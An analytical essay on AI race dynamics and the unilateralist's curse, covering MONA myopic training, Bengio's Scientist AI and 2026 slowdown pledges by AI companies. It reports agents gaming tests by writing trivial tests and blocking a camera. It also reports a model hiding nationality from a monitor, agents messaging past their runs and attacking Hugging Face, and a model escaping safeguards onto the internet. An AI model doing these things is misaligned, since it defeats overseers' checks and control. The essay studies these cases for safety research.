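Deferring to a group requires deciding who belongs to it. A vote among the companies able to build a system would leave out anyone who decided years ago that the system was too dangerous and never acquired the ability to build it. A country's laws can bind its own developers, but countries may then face the curse among themselves, since the one with the most favourable view of the project is the most likely to allow it. If the developers are also in a race, each has a reason to break even an agreement it thinks is wise, in case a rival breaks it first.

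The two problems also call for different policies on information. Pooling evidence is the most direct remedy for the curse, but in the race model more knowledge of capabilities usually makes a disaster more likely. Developers could share what they learn about dangers and keep quiet about how close they are to finishing. That is hard when a single test reveals both, and secrecy about progress makes it harder to build trust.

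The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat faced both a race and the unilateralist's curse in 1939. He realised that uranium might be used to make an immensely powerful bomb, and at first decided to tell nobody. Other scientists could have discovered the same thing. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. An agreement with Germany might have removed his reason to race, and consulting the other scientists might have corrected his estimate of the threat, but the war made both very difficult.

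## What developers have chosen to build and to hold back

The race and curse models assume that developers can build dangerous AI, but they don't explain why those developers would want strong optimisers. If Shah is right that intelligence alone doesn't give a system goals, developers could in principle build something else.

### Why people want systems that pursue goals

Shah considered this in 2019. He thought developers would build goal-directed AI by default, but had doubts about most of the reasons people gave.

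The simplest reason to build goal-directed AI is that people have goals and want help achieving them. Shah replied that this requires only the person and the AI together to pursue a goal. A manager could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan its work for that day without aiming at anything beyond it. He did not claim this would be safe, since a single day of very powerful optimisation might do great damage. He also expected people to delegate most decisions to an AI much more intelligent than they were, and such an AI could look mostly goal-directed.

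Goal-seeking systems can also find methods that people miss. When the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Shah thought this was a good argument for building such systems, but suggested that developers might also exceed human performance by copying human reasoning and running it for longer than any person could think.

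Finally, Shah thought reinforcement learning was the most likely route to AI that outperforms humans. Mathematically, a reinforcement learning agent's objective is to maximise its total reward over time. In practice, the agents of 2019 mostly repeated what had worked before and coped badly with unfamiliar situations. They learned from complete attempts at a task, called episodes, so an AI chief executive would have had to run companies from start to finish many times. Shah expected developers to need a different method for jobs like that, and thought it might not produce AI with goals.

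One commenter added reasons that have little to do with performance. People who don't trust each other could build an agent with explicit goals, check that those goals fairly combine everyone's interests, and let it decide for them. They might also trust it more than an AI controlled by a distant stranger. The other reasons in the economic case favour any system that gets results, but these favour something close to an expected-utility maximiser, because an explicit utility function would be easier to check than a collection of habits.

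### How Shah's doubts have fared

Companies found a way around the problem of training an AI chief executive by trial and error, which is to teach models a great deal before reinforcement learning begins. The models first learn from human writing, then practise tasks that a program or another model can grade. A model that already knows what a budget is doesn't need to learn it by bankrupting companies. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 the leading companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents that plan and act on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent days trying to pass a hacking test.

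Those agents improvised their message board and the attack on Hugging Face, which also casts doubt on the idea that reinforcement learning produces only repetition. But outsiders don't know how far the agents' training had rewarded similar behaviour, so they may have improvised less than it seems.

Shah's expectation that agents that learn this way would pursue goals only until the end of an episode has held up better. A commenter doubted it, because an agent might learn to value something that earns reward without learning to ignore it in later episodes. The reply was that an agent that spent a training episode making money for later would score badly, so training would probably remove the habit. OpenAI's agents mostly worked on the test they were taking, although some arranged for messages to reach other agents after their own runs had ended.

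Shah's example of an agent without goals was one that imitates a person. Another commenter objected that to predict what a goal-directed person would do in a new situation, the imitator would have to reason much as that person does. Even so, a more capable imitator only becomes a closer copy of that person, whereas a person who becomes more capable gets better at achieving their own aims. An imitator rarely finds moves that no person would make, so a developer who wants those moves has a reason to train on results.

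### Rewarding one step at a time

Shah later helped to develop a compromise at Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which trains an agent on one step at a time and leaves the long-term planning to an overseer. Let rᵢ be the reward for step i, and let γ be the factor by which later rewards shrink. The two methods train the agent to choose the action with the highest expected value of:

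- Ordinary reinforcement learning: rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …
- MONA: rᵢ + aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the step leads to.

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Simple tests and thorough tests both receive a reward of 0.9, because both are correct. The program then receives 1.0 if the tests were simple and 0.6 if they were thorough. With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the simple tests with 1.9 and the thorough ones with 1.5, so the agent learns to make its later task easier by writing simple tests. MONA credits both with 0.9, so training gives the agent no reason to prefer simple tests.

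Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. They told it to act as a bad programmer at first, so that training had something to improve. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests. With MONA, it scored lower during training but wrote better programs, according to separate, high-quality tests.

In a second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the wording of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant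 than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the model still hid the information, so pressure from the monitor probably didn't cause the hiding.

With MONA, changing the nationality did not change the model's decisions, and the model did about as well as it could without that information. The only measured accuracy it lost was what it had gained by breaking the rule.

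The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the results in the original team's published data. It then reported a small pilot in which a trained model gave the approval, since real developers won't have a perfect overseer.

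| Training method | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | About a million |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% | About a million |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

Heath trained the agent in the last row for less than a five-hundredth as long as the others, and it mostly failed to learn the task. We therefore can't tell from the figures how much of its large loss in performance came from imperfect approval and how much from too little training. The absence of cheating is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that can barely push one box into a hole is unlikely to handle the two boxes and a camera that cheating would involve.

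MONA stops working if the approval depends on real results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden use of nationality returned. A developer therefore has to pay for good judgements about plans, even when measuring results would be cheaper. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers. It would be unlikely to teach an agent AlphaGo's 37th move, because the move's merits surprised even experts.

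For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and repair. They meant it for far more capable systems, and for special cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

MONA is meant to reduce danger by limiting how far ahead training makes an agent look. It leaves open how consistently the agent pursues its goals. An agent trained this way could perfectly maximise its one-step score and still have less reason to gather resources than an inconsistent agent that plans weeks ahead.

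### Predicting without acting

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants to go further and build a system with no goals of its own. He and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true. They suggest using it for scientific research, to check the actions that AI agents propose, and to help build more capable AI safely.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that such a system would be safe. The argument relies on two restrictions on training. The first restricts how the data represent what people write. If Anna writes that a bridge is safe, the data record that Anna wrote it, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the bridge is safe. This should teach it to explain what people write without adopting their aims, including their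 wish to survive.

The second restriction is that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody uses it. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail might frighten its customers into withdrawing their money, and so come true. A system rewarded for the result could learn to make such forecasts. Under this restriction, the bank's failure could appear only as an observation in the data for a later training run.

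Bengio and colleagues then prove, under stated conditions, that

the probability of training a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

To define R, they group randomly initialised predictors by performance on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

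Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would need many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan can succeed only if the predictor underestimates the danger in ten separate answers, and a random predictor does this one time in ten for each answer. If the errors are independent, all ten will occur together one time in ten billion. But a single flaw that affected all ten answers would make this far more likely. Safety under the theorem therefore depends on the sizes of R and C, which Bengio and colleagues argue are small but do not measure. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, says the team has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

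Neither the paper nor the announcement gives performance figures to compare with MONA's. LawZero's claim that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety is about predictions. A company that wants an AI to run its warehouse needs it to take actions, and the design rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, which is a direct way to teach an agent to act well. The design also includes a guardrail that withholds any answer judged too risky, so users will sometimes get no answer.

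Developers could write separate code that uses the predictor to choose actions. Suppose the code gets the predictor's estimate of how likely each of a million warehouse plans is to succeed, then carries out the plan with the highest estimate. The predictor still has no goals, but the whole system is a strong optimiser again. It will tend to choose plans whose chances the predictor overestimates, just as the chemist's program chose overrated molecules. The guardrail might catch harmful plans, but the formal argument doesn't cover larger agents built around the predictor. LawZero is now working on such agents, which suggests that even people who want AI without goals expect demand for systems that act.

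### Slowing down together

A developer that adopts a safer but weaker design may lose customers to one that doesn't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written about this pressure for much of 2026. Semafor reported that he argued in a January essay that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In the race model, this is high enmity towards some rivals, because he thinks their success would itself be very bad. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, took the essay as a commitment to keep racing because others would go ahead regardless.

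By September, Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, and warned that commercial incentives could cause "a race to the bottom". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* summarises his proposal in three steps:

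1. Independent evaluators get the same access to a company's systems as its employees.
2. The leading AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits.
3. Governments extend this coordination internationally, including to authoritarian states.

This is what a worried developer would ask for under the race model. A team that slows down alone may lose to a less careful rival, so it wants rules that others will follow too and a way to check that they do.

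The replies also fit the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should slow its pace and promised to admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Agreeing in public commits a company to very little, and a company can admit evaluators without slowing down. But evaluators could help companies trust each other's promises, which matters if each will hold back only when the others do.

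Governments were less willing. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Trump's stated reason was about winning, so his refusal fits a race better than the veto version of the curse, even though either country can block an agreement that needs both.

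### Slowing down alone

A company that holds back on its own is harder to explain with the race model. There were two examples in the autumn of 2026, one more informative than the other.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. The delay is only weak evidence against a race. Even in the race model, a team gains nothing by winning if its AI then causes a disaster, so a team that learns its system is more dangerous than it thought has a selfish reason to be more careful. The delay isn't evidence of the curse either, since OpenAI was responding to what it had learned about its own model.

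Anthropic's delay is more informative, because the company says no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from data, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment.

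A six-week pause in pretraining would be hard to explain if every developer in a race always cut safety as far as it could. But in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a team that knows it is ahead can spend some of its lead on precautions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause would use up half of a three-month lead, which the model could allow, but it would count against the model if Anthropic was level with OpenAI or behind.

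Anthropic also lost less than six weeks of progress. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei said would make up for part of the delay. He also said the company would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. A long extension while rivals kept training would be stronger evidence that Anthropic was willing to fall behind.

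The clearest sign of competitive pressure is the difference between what Anthropic did alone and what Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. Anthropic adopted an experimental waiting period of 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable ones. For legislation, Amodei proposed an initial wait of about 60 to 90 days, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese version of the article. A developer in a race would accept a little restraint alone and much more if its rivals had to accept it too. But a company may also want to try a short wait before committing to a long one.

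Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A company would have to show that it had reliable safeguards for the next level of capability before moving up to it. According to UA.News, they wanted the whole industry to agree on safety rules because more careful companies would otherwise lose to rivals that ignored the risks. They did not say in their essay what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

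OpenAI also promised to regularly publish a measure of its models' intelligence, based on how accurately they predict text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate this measure differently, which makes comparisons hard. Better comparisons would make a limit easier to enforce, but without an agreement they could make the race more dangerous, because each company would see how close its rivals are.

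Even companies that want such an agreement may not be free to make one, because the authorities might treat competitors who jointly decide to slow down as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. This is a practical reason for Amodei to prefer legislation, though he may have others.

### Whether developers disagree about the danger

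A release would be a clear case of the unilateralist's curse only if the company behind it judged the system safe after others with similar abilities had held back because they thought it too dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, both say in their statements that the risks are serious, and acknowledge that slowing down could lose them business. If they built something dangerous anyway, pressure from rivals would explain it better than an unusually optimistic estimate of the risks.

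The curse may have applied earlier, when people decided whether to work on AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls that he became involved in work on AI's risks as early as 2016, and that the lack of easy answers made him ask whether to work in the field at all. Anyone who asked the same question and concluded that the technology was too dangerous may have stayed away. The people now running AI companies are therefore likely to be more optimistic than the average person who considered working on AI. They also had other reasons to go ahead. Amodei's include the fear that authoritarian powers would otherwise control AI.

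Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems, and on whether they are willing, or required, to hold them back. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. His argument challenges the assumption in Bostrom and colleagues' model that a project has the same value whoever carries it out. If careful developers do build safer AI, one of them could have a good reason to go ahead even when it wishes nobody would.

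But the curse can also arise in another way. Suppose five developers each estimate how safe AI would be in their own hands, and each goes ahead if its estimate is high enough. The developer that most overestimates its own care is then the most likely to go ahead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi makes a related criticism of Anthropic. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a successful and responsible company pushes others to copy its practices. According to thezvi, this can spread good practices, but Anthropic's own standards are woefully inadequate for superintelligence. On that view, the company also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

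Amodei bases his claim that the strategy works partly on recruitment. When new employees chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If that is right, some precautions help a company compete, and the race is less dangerous than it would be in a model where every precaution slows a team down. But Amodei heads the company that benefits, and his account is more likely to hold for practices that job candidates can see.

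The same caution applies to the companies' explanations for holding back. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a share offering, and announced the delay 11 days after the shares started trading. Critics have accused the company of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slowdown would benefit AI laboratories financially, because each new model costs far more than the last. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, but his company sells equipment for building AI and would lose orders in a slowdown.

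If Albergotti is right, a delay may save a company money, and would then be weak evidence that the company would give up an advantage for safety. The share price doesn't settle the matter. UA.News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, but that same day a broker recommended them and the company joined a major stock index.
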